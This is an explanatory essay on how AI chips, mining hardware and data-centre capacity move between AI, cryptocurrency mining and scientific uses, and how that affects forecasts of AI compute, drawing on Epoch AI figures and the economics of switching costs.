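# How AI chips and data-centre capacity shift between uses, and what this does to compute forecasts

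## Accelerators, their uses and how compute is counted

Accelerators are chips that carry out many calculations at once. Companies buy most of them to build and run artificial-intelligence (AI) models, and forecasters add up those purchases to estimate how much computing capacity, or compute, AI developers will have in coming years. Many of the chips also have other uses, as do the buildings that house them and the factories that make them, and owners switch when another use pays better.

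The owner of an Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming computers, can rent it out by the hour on vast.ai, a marketplace where AI researchers and start-ups hire graphics cards. The owner can also use it to mine Pearl, a cryptocurrency that launched in spring 2026. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) reports a median asking price on vast.ai of $1.20 an hour on 31 May 2026, or $28.80 for a full day. Tom's Hardware, in *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026), put the card's mining revenue at about $33.80 a day at first and $17.19 by the end of May. Before electricity and fees, mining went from slightly better than renting to clearly worse, at least for an owner who could keep the card rented for more than about 60% of the day. At the lowest asking price on vast.ai, $0.30 an hour, mining still earned more.

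Some owners did switch. Basu cites a tutorial video in which a miner describes moving five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to Pearl and earning $220 a day. That is $44 a card per day, which is probably the top of the range, since it is well above the tracker's figure and the miner was urging viewers to do the same.

Five gaming cards are too few to matter to a forecast of AI compute, but the owner of a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips faces the same kind of choice, as does a memory maker deciding what to produce next quarter. If capacity can move between uses like this, how much can anyone infer about next year's AI compute from a count of today's?

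### What accelerators do, and for whom

An ordinary processor works through a few streams of instructions very fast. An accelerator has thousands of simpler arithmetic units working in parallel, which suits jobs that split into many small, independent calculations. Engineers developed the graphics processor (GPU) to draw video-game scenes, where each point on the screen needs its own calculation. Accelerators also suit neural networks, because running one is mostly matrix multiplication, which consists of many multiplications and additions. Nvidia's AI chips descend from its graphics chips and are still called GPUs, while Google and Amazon designed their own accelerators for AI, the TPU and Trainium respectively. A single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, according to the research institute Epoch AI in *What you need to know about AI chips*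 (2026).

AI developers use the chips in two main ways. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, and it needs chips for as long as people use the model. Developers also run research experiments on the same chips.

Chatbots account for only part of the demand for accelerators. Recommender systems, the software that picks which posts and advertisements a person sees, also run on them. Instagram's feed, for example, runs on large transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Scientists use accelerators to simulate physical systems. AMD's MI300A is a chip more for scientific computing than for AI, and most of the 44,500 that AMD supplied for El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, arrived in mid-2024 (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales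 Documentation*).

Cryptocurrency mining differs from the other uses because its calculations have no value except as proof that a machine did them. A cryptocurrency keeps a shared public ledger, and in proof-of-work mining, machines compete to add the next batch of entries. They guess repeatedly until one guess produces a number below a target set by the network, and the winner collects new coins. Every guess has the same tiny chance of winning, so a miner's expected income is proportional to its share of all guesses. The number of guesses a machine or network makes per second is its hash rate.

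According to Basu's figures, the Pearl network paid out about 2.1 million coins a day, worth roughly $1.6 million at the June 2026 price of $0.76. A miner who supplied 1% of the calculation could expect about $16,000 a day. The payout does not grow when more machines join, so each new card reduces the income of the cards already there. If the coin price also falls, a card's daily revenue can halve in weeks, as the RTX 5090's did.

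Unusually, each guess in Pearl mining involves a matrix multiplication, and Pearl's backers market the mining as useful AI work. Basu tested this claim and found that the network accepts multiplications of random numbers, and that the most common mining program appears to contain no code for running AI models. Basu concedes that the search could have missed hidden code, but the program used about 3 gigabytes of memory on a card, whereas a language model at that scale would need 16 or more. A card mining Pearl is therefore almost certainly doing no AI work at the same time, even though mining uses the same kind of arithmetic.

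### From chip sales to a forecast

Epoch AI keeps a public count of AI compute, and its method illustrates how such forecasts are made. It starts from sales. Chip designers publish revenue far more often than unit numbers, so for Nvidia, which accounts for over 60% of the total, Epoch AI takes quarterly AI chip revenue, splits it between chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and divides by estimated prices. For Google's TPUs it uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. For Amazon it relies mainly on company disclosures and the size of known data centres.

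Nvidia once disclosed enough to check Epoch AI's estimates of its chip shipments, which are based on revenue and guesses about price. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. These estimates are close given the method, but the one for Blackwell, the newer and more powerful chip, was about 17% too low.

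Counting chips alone is misleading because a 2025 chip does several times the work of a 2020 one. Epoch AI therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and its peak speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that AI developers now commonly use. To convert another chip, Epoch AI divides its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips, according to its *AI Chip Sales* page. Google's TPUv7 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The ratios below follow from Epoch AI's data.

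| Chip | Designer | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 (a weakened version for the Chinese market) | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.3 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.7 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.3 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 |
| Blackwell, in the GB200 system | Nvidia | 2.5 |

These are theoretical speeds, and how closely real performance matches them depends on the task. Jason Li estimated in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit compute from the same purchases grew 2.6-fold. This difference matters if chips move between tasks, because a fleet's size in H100-equivalents stays the same but its capacity for the new task may differ.

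The compute stock is the total capacity of the chips installed at a given date. New sales add to it and retirements reduce it. Epoch AI does not model retirements, on the grounds that recent sales are much larger than older ones. This is reasonable for now. If the stock triples every year, scrapping every chip more than two years old would remove only about 11% of it.

A chip that Nvidia has sold may not be installed yet. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it spoke of weeks. Nvidia may also book a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, for instance when it sells to a firm that assembles servers. Forecasters have to guess the lag between sale and installation, and this guess affects their forecasts more than most of their other assumptions.

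The last step is to work out who uses the capacity. Ownership is a poor guide, because OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's share from electricity. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. An H100, with its share of the surrounding equipment, needs about 1,450 watts, and a Blackwell chip about 2,090 watts. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales, and arrives at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 and the going price of a chip-hour, is 1.64 million. The agreement is reassuring, though the first estimate depends on an assumed mix of chips and the second on assumed prices.

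### The current total and its growth

Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if the lag between sale and operation is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. So roughly a fifth to two fifths of all the AI compute ever sold was not yet running. The assumed lag also affects any share calculated from the running total. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents are 11% of the larger total and nearly 15% of the smaller one.

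Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the capacity designers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s, it grew about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. A lull between chip generations could explain them, since Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the quarter that ended in July.

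An older Epoch AI figure, growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, is still cited. It describes the whole stock and includes the 2023 surge, while the newer figure describes additions, so the two do not contradict each other. Projecting today's stock forward at 3.3 times a year assumes that the surge will repeat.

The stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so about 13 million were added that year. If 2026 sales are 2.5 times as high, they will add about 33 million and bring the cumulative total above 50 million by the end of the year. Broadcom's deliveries give some indication of whether this is plausible. Its TPU shipments doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of what all designers combined had sold by the end of 2025.

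Longer-range forecasts usually start from spending. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, or roughly 1.4-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that new capacity should grow about 2.4-fold a year (1.7 × 1.4), close to the rate Epoch AI measured. The match depends on chips keeping a steady share of capital spending, which also pays for buildings and power equipment.

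These calculations ignore the fact that some chips sold for AI do other work and some other chips do AI work. Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its count, so when the five RTX 5090s went from AI inference to Pearl, AI lost a little capacity that the total had never included. The total does include El Capitan's chips, although they are used mainly for science. Each is just under one H100-equivalent, so together they amount to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.2% of the stock, which is too little to matter much. The capacity of gaming cards is harder to estimate, although Nvidia's data-centre division has brought in over 80% of the company's revenue since 2024.

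### How capacity moves

A chip can change task or user. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI, a rival developer, had built for its own models. The site holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, perhaps a quarter of Anthropic's total at the end of 2025. The deal did not change the world's compute stock, but a forecast for either company based on its earlier capacity would have been badly wrong.

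The owner of a bitcoin mine can also convert the site to AI. The mine's machines are ASICs, chips that do a single task, and are useless for AI. But the site has a large electricity connection, so the owner can clear out the machines and rent the space, power and cooling to a tenant who brings accelerators, an arrangement called colocation. This adds no chips to the world's supply, but it can shorten the wait between sale and operation, because chips sit in warehouses when there is no power to run them. That wait accounts for the gap between 12 and 16 million.

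Factories can also shift between uses. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, also makes smartphone chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits next to AI chips, and they also supply memory for phones, cars and games consoles. In 2025 demand from AI drove up prices in all of those markets. When a manufacturer switches a production line to AI parts, more accelerators can be made. This affects the first step of a compute forecast, the number of chips available to sell.

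## When an owner moves a chip to another use

Each of these moves starts when an owner works out what the same equipment would earn elsewhere. Kurtulmus and Daniel (2018) described this choice for graphics cards in *Trustless Machine Learning Contracts*. They proposed contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network that can also run small programs. Anyone could post a data set and a reward, and the program would pay whoever trained the best model on it. This would put a market price on training, so miners could switch their cards at any moment between mining and training, depending on which paid more. The contracts looked impractical for anything large, since storing even MNIST, a small standard set of handwritten digits, on Ethereum would have cost about $300,000 at January 2018 prices. But rental marketplaces now provide an hourly price, and owners of graphics cards do make the choice that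 Kurtulmus and Daniel described.

Their sketch left out the cost of switching and the risk that prices will soon change again. Both can lead an owner to keep a machine in its current use long after another use has begun to pay more.

### The rule for one owner

An owner choosing between uses needs to compare net earnings per hour, which is income averaged over busy and idle hours, minus electricity and fees. A rented card earns only while it has a customer. MiningBoard's *GPU Mining vs AI Rental* (2026), a guide on a site that tracks mining profits, puts typical occupancy at 60% to 85%. A card listed at $0.40 an hour and rented three quarters of the time therefore brings in an average of $0.30 an hour before electricity and fees. A mining card earns around the clock but also draws full power the whole time.

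What the card would earn in its best other use is its opportunity cost in the present one. The owner who moves it gains the difference for as long as the difference lasts, and pays the switching cost, the one-off expense and lost time of the move, once. So moving pays if

(e_B − e_A) × T > S

where e_A and e_B are net hourly earnings in the present and the new use, T is the number of hours the owner expects the gap to last, and S is the switching cost.

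Suppose a card earns $0.15 an hour in one use and $0.30 in another, and switching costs $50. Switching earns the owner an extra $3.60 a day, so the gap in earnings must last about 14 days to repay the cost. If the owner expects to pay another $50 to move the card back later, the gap must last about 28 days.

Switching a gaming card between renting and mining costs far less than $50 if the software for both is already installed. According to MiningBoard, the switch takes 5 to 10 minutes while the drivers restart. Ten idle minutes at $0.30 an hour cost 5 cents, which the owner recovers in 20 minutes if the new use earns $0.15 an hour more. The owner can rent the card out during business hours in America and Europe and mine overnight. A cost of $50 would be realistic for an owner who has to pay a technician for an hour, and one who has promised the chip to a customer for a year must also count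 the penalty for breaking the contract.

The gap may also shrink after the owner moves the card, as it does in mining whenever other people make the same move. If the $3.60 daily gain halves every two weeks, the owner needs about 23 days to earn back $50 instead of 14. If it halves every week, the total gain never exceeds about $36, so the owner never recovers the $50, even though the first day's gain is the same.

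In November 2026 MiningBoard showed an RTX 4090, the top gaming card of the generation before the 5090, earning $3.37 a day from mining and $8.39 from rental. A miner who spent $50 to switch would recover it in ten days. The site directs readers to the sign-up pages of rental marketplaces, so its rental figure may be somewhat high.

### Why owners wait

No owner knows T, though the rule treats it as known. Suppose renting pays $3.00 a day more than mining, moving costs $50, and the owner is planning four weeks ahead. Over 28 days, moving earns an extra $84, or $34 after the cost of the move, so the owner should move under the rule. Now suppose that after a week the gap will either double to $6.00 or fall to zero, with equal probability, and stay there for the remaining three weeks. The expected gap is still $3.00 a day, so the expected profit from moving today is still $34.

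An owner who waits a week gives up $21. If the gap then disappears, the owner stays put and avoids the $50 cost of moving. If it doubles to $6.00 a day, the owner moves and makes $76 over the remaining 21 days, after paying the $50. The average of zero and $76 is $38, which is $4 more than the owner would make by moving at once.

Waiting is better here because it saves the $50 in the half of cases where the move would be useless, an average saving of $25. Moving at once is better only if a week's gain exceeds $25, which requires a gap of more than $3.57 a day. If the owner were certain that the gap would last four weeks, $1.79 a day would be enough. The uncertainty doubles the gap needed to justify moving the card, even though the average outcome is the same.

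Once the card is in the rental market, mining has to pay $3.57 a day more than renting before it is worth going back, if the owner faces the same cost and the same kind of uncertainty. At prices between this threshold and the one for leaving mining, the card stays in its current use. Two owners of identical cards can therefore both be right to keep them in different uses on the same day, at the same prices.

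Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the general theory, which economists call real options because the chance to invest later has value, like a financial option. The theory applies when the owner cannot get the outlay back and can put off the decision until there is more information (Pindyck, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, 1990). In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) studied a firm that can enter or leave a business while the price moves at random. The firm should enter only at a price above its running cost plus interest on the entry cost, and leave only at a price below its running cost minus interest on the exit cost. In his numerical solutions, the gap between the two prices was significant even when the sunk costs were small. Real firms seem to behave this way. Dixit (1992) noted in *Investment and Hysteresis* that they wait to invest until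 prices are well above long-run average cost, and that they stay in business for long periods at an operating loss.

According to *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, higher sunk costs generally tend to widen the band, but greater price volatility widens it only for some kinds of price movement. A well-established firm is also more likely to leave after a shock that looks lasting.

MiningBoard's advice to people who rent out cards amounts to an informal version of the band. It recommends going back to mining only if occupancy has been below 50% for at least two consecutive weeks, similar cards are also unrented, and mining pays meaningfully more.

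### From one owner to a whole market

Owners have different switching costs, contracts and expectations, so a change in prices moves some of them and leaves the others where they are. Economists summarise the combined response with one formula:

Q_A / Q_B = k (P_A / P_B)^σ

Q_A and Q_B are the amounts of capacity in uses A and B, for example in H100-equivalents, and P_A and P_B are the net returns per unit of capacity in each. The constant k is the value of Q_A/Q_B when the returns are equal, and is above 1 if more of the chips suit A. The exponent σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in Q_A/Q_B when P_A/P_B changes by one percent.

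If k = 1 and returns are equal, capacity is split 50/50 between A and B. If the return in A then rises by 30% relative to B and σ = 2, the ratio of capacity in A to capacity in B becomes 1.3² = 1.69, a split of about 63/37. The size of this shift depends heavily on σ.

| σ | Share of capacity in A after a 30% rise in its relative return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 53% |
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 63% |
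| 10 | 93% |

At σ = 0, the two uses need different machines, so owners don't move any between them, whatever the price. At very large σ, the machines are interchangeable and free to move, so owners would move all of them out of the lower-paying use in response to almost any lasting difference in return.

The 30% in this calculation is the difference in returns that remains after the machines have moved. As capacity moves from B to A, the return per chip falls in A and rises in B. If doubling the capacity in either use halves its return per chip, and demand for A rises by 30%, then with σ = 2 the split moves only from 50/50 to about 54/46. At that point, A pays just 9% more than B. Putting the initial 30% jump in rents into the formula would therefore predict a shift about three times too large.

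In the formula, the split depends only on today's returns, so a price that rises and then falls back leaves it unchanged. With a waiting band, a small rise may not lead any owner to switch, and a large one may lead some to switch and not switch back when the price falls. An estimate of σ from a boom may therefore be of little use for predicting the bust that follows.

How long the market has had to respond matters even more. *Technology Adoption under Relative Factor Price Uncertainty* (Kasahara, 2004) starts from the fact that a plant has more choice of technology before it invests than after it has installed a machine. Trade economists make a similar distinction. In the model in *Intersectoral Capital Mobility, Wage Stickiness, and the Case for Adjustment Assistance* (Neary, 1982), capital cannot leave its sector in the short run, and the economy takes time to settle after world prices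 change. According to *Relative prices and investment*, if machines are specific to one activity, an economy's response to prices depends heavily on how fast it is investing.

The stock of AI chips can grow so fast that most of the long-run adjustment to a change in returns happens within a year, without anyone moving an old chip. Suppose that installed chips are split evenly between A and B and cannot change use, while buyers divide new chips between the two with σ = 2. A 30% rise in A's relative return then puts 63% of new chips into A. If the stock triples within the year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, two thirds of the chips at the end of the year are new, and A's share of the total rises from 50% to about 59%. If the stock grows by only 20%, A's share reaches 52%.

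### Mining and its fixed reward

Most uses of a chip pay less per chip as more chips enter, and how quickly the pay falls depends on customers. In mining, it depends on a fixed daily payout that all the machines share. The network keeps the payout fixed by making each guess less likely to win when more machines join. Bitcoin makes this adjustment every 2,016 blocks (batches of ledger entries), or about every two weeks.

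Let R be the total daily reward in dollars and N the number of identical machines. Each machine earns R/N a day. Let c be what an hour of mining costs the owner. For a graphics card this is the electricity plus whatever the card would otherwise have earned in net terms, and for a machine that can only mine it is the electricity plus the cost of the hardware spread over its life. Owners keep joining while R/N is more than 24c and leave when it is less. Economists call this free entry, and it stops when the two are equal, at

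N = R / (24c)

A coin that pays out $1.2 million a day, with c at $0.25 an hour, supports 200,000 cards. If AI companies bid up rents until c is $0.50, the number falls to 100,000. A 1% rise in c always removes about 1% of the cards, and a 1% rise in the reward always adds 1%.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the capacity mining can release. If this coin collapsed completely, it would release only 200,000 cards, however strong AI companies' demand for chips was. A forecaster can apply the formula to a real coin using only the payout, which is public, and a good estimate of c.

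The example assumes a fixed coin price and identical machines. R is a number of coins multiplied by a price, so if the price falls by 30%, the number of cards falls to 140,000. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026) also assumes identical machines for bitcoin, with every participant paying the same price for hardware. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for Bitcoin's Price* (2025) lets miners' costs differ and determines the coin's price and the hash rate together. Each miner then keeps mining as long as the income covers their own costs, and the active miner with the highest costs just breaks even.

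When cards have different costs, the number used for mining responds less to the reward. Suppose the cheapest card costs $0.05 an hour to run and the cost of the next card to join rises steadily, by $0.10 for every 100,000 cards. At a reward of $1.2 million, the last card to join costs $0.25 and there are 200,000 cards, as before. If the reward doubles, the formula for identical machines gives 400,000 cards. With rising costs the number is about 292,000, because each additional card could earn more elsewhere than the one before, so its owner needs a higher return to switch it to mining. The cheapest cards also make a profit that free entry would have removed if all cards were alike.

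*Pricing Security in Proof-of-Work Systems* (Bissias, Böhme and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two coins mined with the same machines, which can make six guesses a second in total. One coin pays twice as much as the other. If the guesses are split three and three, a guess on the richer coin earns twice as much, so miners move towards it. As they move, earnings per guess fall on the richer coin and rise on the other. With four guesses on the richer coin and two on the other, earnings per guess are equal and nobody gains by moving. Machines that can move freely therefore divide between the coins in proportion to each coin's total reward.

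Bissias and colleagues checked this against Bitcoin and its offshoot Bitcoin Cash, which the same machines can mine with negligible switching cost. Between January 2018 and August 2020, coin prices alone predicted the division of computing power between the two with an error below 0.6%, and the division tended to change within hours of a price change. The later *Pricing Security in Proof-of-Work Systems* (2022), with data up to January 2022, puts the error at 0.91% at most. Switching between uses is about as easy here as it gets for real machines, so these results are a poor guide to how quickly chips would move between mining and AI, where the software, customers and contracts also change.

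Bissias and colleagues also found a close fit, with an error of 0.45%, for Bitcoin and Litecoin, which need different machines. For this pair, they measured each coin's share of the money value of mining power, using the going price of a guess on each network. This fit does not require any machine to switch coins. If Litecoin's reward rises and the number of Litecoin machines is fixed, the price of renting one rises until spending matches the reward. Spending on scarce AI chips could likewise shift quickly while the number of chips in each use hardly changed.

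Very mobile machines can also destabilise a network. In *Miners' Reward Elasticity and Stability of Competing Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, Kawaguchi and Noda estimated how strongly miners respond to rewards by studying a halving, a scheduled 50% cut in new coins per block. They conclude in the published version that Bitcoin's adjustment rule is stable on its own only if a 1% rise in the reward draws less than 1% more computing power. For example, if the network sets mining 1% too easy and this draws in 3% more machines, the next adjustment makes it 3% too hard. Even more machines then leave, and each correction overshoots by more than the last.

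### Machines that cannot leave

In about 2013, Bitcoin miners moved from graphics cards, which have other uses, to ASICs built only for mining. Prat and Walter (2018), in *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, point out that buying a graphics card was reversible, because a miner could sell it to a video gamer if the coin price fell. An ASIC can be sold only to other miners, whose returns are also low when mining pays badly.

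In one model of cryptocurrency mining, miners buy new machines only when the reward per unit of computing power reaches a ceiling. Their purchases then push the reward back down, so it never rises above the ceiling. Below the ceiling is a range of inaction, where the reward is too low to attract new machines but high enough to keep existing ones running. The ceiling falls over time as the hardware improves.

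The ceiling also rises with the volatility of the coin price, but for a different reason than in the four-week example above. The owner in that example could wait a week and still find the opportunity open. In mining, a competitor would take it first, so waiting has no value. Volatility still discourages entry because new miners join after a price rise and cap each miner's gains, while nothing limits the losses after a fall. Real-options reasoning therefore fits an owner with a private opportunity, such as a site with a rare power connection, better than it fits the owner of one of 200,000 identical cards.

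Prat and Walter simulated Bitcoin's computing power from the exchange rate, the network's rules and two fitted numbers, which were the ceiling and the rate of technical progress. Each day, the simulated network stays the same size unless the reward has risen enough, in which case it grows until new machines only just pay for themselves. The simulation closely tracked the real network from April 2011 to January 2013, when most miners used graphics cards, and from October 2014 to March 2017, when they used ASICs. When fitted on only the early part of the ASIC period, the model still forecast the rest well. It did worse around the July 2016 halving, which real miners anticipated but simulated miners did not, and after jumps of 30% or more in a day, when miners had to wait for manufacturers to deliver. The published paper, Prat and Walter (2021), also reports that miners spent a significant share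 of their rewards on equipment, as one would expect if competition keeps profits low.

The simulated network can never shrink, because the model has no way for a machine to leave. The real network sometimes shrank, especially in the years when it ran on graphics cards. This fits the idea that owners move reusable machines to other uses when the price drops, but the evidence is weak because the reward was also much more volatile in those years.

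Budish (2023), in *Trust at Scale*, splits the hourly mining cost c into electricity and a hardware charge, and takes the hardware share to be about 40%. An ASIC owner who has already paid for the machine and can do nothing else with it compares income with the electricity bill alone, so the reward must fall by more than 40% before it pays to switch off any machine. The owner of a reusable card also counts the rent the card could earn elsewhere, so cards start to leave as soon as the reward falls. The table applies this to a network of identical machines and assumes that pay in the other use stays the same.

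| Fall in mining reward | Reusable machines still mining | Single-purpose machines still mining |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 100% |
| 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% |

Machines that leave the right-hand column do no other work, and their owners mothball them.

The middle column probably overstates how fast owners leave mining. If 100,000 cards come onto the rental market at once, rents fall, and some owners will then earn more by mining than by renting out their cards. MiningBoard says the big risk for people who rent out cards is that rates would collapse if every miner switched.

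Budish drew the distinction because it affects a coin's security. Someone who controls most of a network's computing power can rewrite its recent entries and spend the same coins twice. If the machines are reusable, an attacker needs to pay for them only for the hours of the attack, and they can then return to other work. An attacker who owns ASICs and ruins the coin also ruins the value of the machines, which Budish estimated at around $10 billion for the whole Bitcoin network. Coins that depend on graphics cards are therefore cheaper to attack because the cards can move to AI work.

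Specialisation also blocks movement in the other direction. ASICs are reportedly about 10,000 times as efficient at bitcoin mining as reusable chips such as graphics processors. Budish calculated that all the reusable computing power of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, would provide less than 0.1% of Bitcoin's hash rate. No plausible rise in the bitcoin price would make it worth moving an AI chip into bitcoin mining, so σ between those two uses is effectively zero.

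## Which chips can do which work

Bitcoin mining and AI are an extreme case, since chips can move to some extent between most other uses. How well a chip does in a new use depends on what it was designed for. The kinds of arithmetic it does fast matter, but its memory, links to other chips and software often matter more.

### Arithmetic

Mining, AI and scientific simulation all use simple operations on numbers, but in different formats. Bitcoin's hash function, SHA-256, adds and scrambles 32-bit whole numbers, and one wrong bit ruins the result. Simulations mostly use 64-bit floating-point numbers (FP64), which hold about 16 significant digits. A climate model calculates thousands of small time steps, each starting from the result of the last, so rounding errors build up unless every one of them is tiny. Neural networks tolerate less precise numbers, so developers train them largely in 16-bit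 formats, which hold two or three significant digits, and often run the finished models in 8 bits or 4.

Circuits for short numbers take up much less of a chip than circuits for long ones, so AI chips have far more short-number circuits. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 does 34 trillion 64-bit (FP64) operations a second, less than 2% of its 8-bit speed. AMD's MI300A, the chip in El Capitan, counts as about one H100-equivalent but does 61 trillion, so it could replace nearly two H100s in a simulation that uses FP64 throughout. An RTX 4090 gaming card does only about 1.3 trillion.

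A bitcoin ASIC cannot run AI workloads, because its circuits carry out the steps of SHA-256 in a fixed order and no software can make them multiply matrices.

### Memory, links and software

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces a little shorter than a word, and it answers a request in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which is nearly all matrix multiplication, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits this phase. It then generates the answer one token at a time, reading its parameters from memory again for each token. If the parameters take up M bytes and the model reads all of them for each token, memory that delivers W bytes a second limits one user to W/M tokens a second, however fast the chip's arithmetic is. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, which shortens the reading.

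Nvidia's H200 has the same processor and peak speed as the H100, but its memory is larger and about 1.4 times as fast. The H200 generates up to 1.9 times as much text as the H100 with Llama 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC. That gain exceeds the increase in memory speed, so part of it probably comes from the memory's larger size, which lets the chip serve more users at once.

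Too little memory can also rule a chip out. Wing VC estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, stored in 16-bit numbers, needs about 1,053 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so its owner has to compress the model or split it across servers, while a server with eight H200s can hold the whole model.

Training needs far more memory than inference. Besides each parameter, the chips store its correction and usually two running averages of past corrections. Together these can take 16 bytes per parameter, compared with one byte for running the model in 8 bits. Training a model with two trillion parameters would need 32 terabytes for these values alone, which would fill about 111 of Nvidia's GB300s, the later version of its Blackwell chip, with 288 gigabytes each.

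Groq's LPU, an inference chip, has its memory on the processor itself and moves data at 150 terabytes a second, roughly 15 times as fast as Nvidia's B200, according to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*. This speed makes it very good at generating text. But it holds only a few hundred megabytes, so storing a training run could take tens of thousands of LPUs.

Large training runs also need fast links, because the chips exchange parameters and intermediate results at every step and sit idle while waiting for data. According to *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), Nvidia trained a two-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GB300s and kept 98.2% of the ideal speed-up when it tripled the cluster from 4,096. It scheduled the exchange separately for each matrix multiplication, so that data moved while the chips were calculating.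 In inference, a card that holds the whole model needs no links to other cards. Chips with slow links can therefore move into inference much more easily than into large-scale training.

Software is the one factor that can change after the owner has bought the chip. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch and serve them with programs such as vLLM and SGLang, so a chip that these programs do not support is of little use to them. Nvidia has long had the advantage in software support. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google is now working with the maintainers of all three programs to make them run on TPUs. Software tuning also speeds up chips already in use. In the November 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, it improved training results on unchanged hardware by about 20% for AMD and by 20% to 85% for Nvidia, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf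 Training v6.1*.

| Move | Does it work? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin ASIC to AI | No | Circuits that compute only SHA-256 |
| Ethereum-era graphics card to AI | For small models | Good memory speed, but often only 8 to 12 gigabytes |
| Gaming card to AI inference | For models that fit | At most 24 to 32 gigabytes on the best cards, and slow links |
| AI chip to scientific simulation | Varies by chip | FP64 speed |
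| AI chip to mining | Not for bitcoin; yes for coins mined on graphics cards | Memory speed, for Ethereum-type coins |
| Inference chip to large-scale training | Rarely, if designed only for inference | Memory size and links |

Ethereum mining, like text generation, was limited mainly by how fast a chip could read memory. Each guess took 64 reads of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes in all, from a data set of at least about 4 gigabytes. Nvidia's CMP 170HX, a mining card, reads 1,493 gigabytes a second, which allows at most 182 million guesses a second. It is rated at 164 million, or 90% of that limit. An H100 reads memory 2.2 times as fast, so its limit is 2.2 times as high, but most of its matrix circuits would be idle. Pearl's guesses are matrix multiplications, so an AI chip may do relatively better at mining it.

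Model size limits what gaming cards can do. Before ChatGPT, factories made close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, and Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that such chips "could easily be repurposed" for language models. This is true for models of modest size. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer card were a year or less behind the most capable models on several benchmarks. But a two-trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte even when stored in 4-bit numbers, so it would need 32 cards with 32 gigabytes each, passing data over slow links. Owners of gaming cards can therefore compete mainly for customers who are content with smaller models.

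### A card sold only for mining

In 2021 Nvidia launched the CMP series, graphics processors without display outputs that it sold only to cryptocurrency miners, partly to keep its gaming cards available to gamers. The top model, the CMP 170HX, cost $4,000 to $5,000. It has the same underlying design as the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, but with 70 processor blocks in use instead of 108. Nvidia restricted most of the functions that miners did not need, presumably to stop people from buying the card as a cheap A100. The cards lost their main use when Ethereum stopped using proof-of-work in 2022.

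In *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, Xing (2025) tested how much AI work a cryptocurrency-mining GPU could do. The table compares the speed the card's design allows with the speed Xing measured, in trillions of operations a second.

| Number format | Design maximum | As sold | After a software change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 50.5 | About 50 in low-level tests, 6.3 in PyTorch | No change |
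| FP32 | 12.6 | 0.39 | 6.2 |
| FP64 | 6.3 | 0.19 | No known fix |

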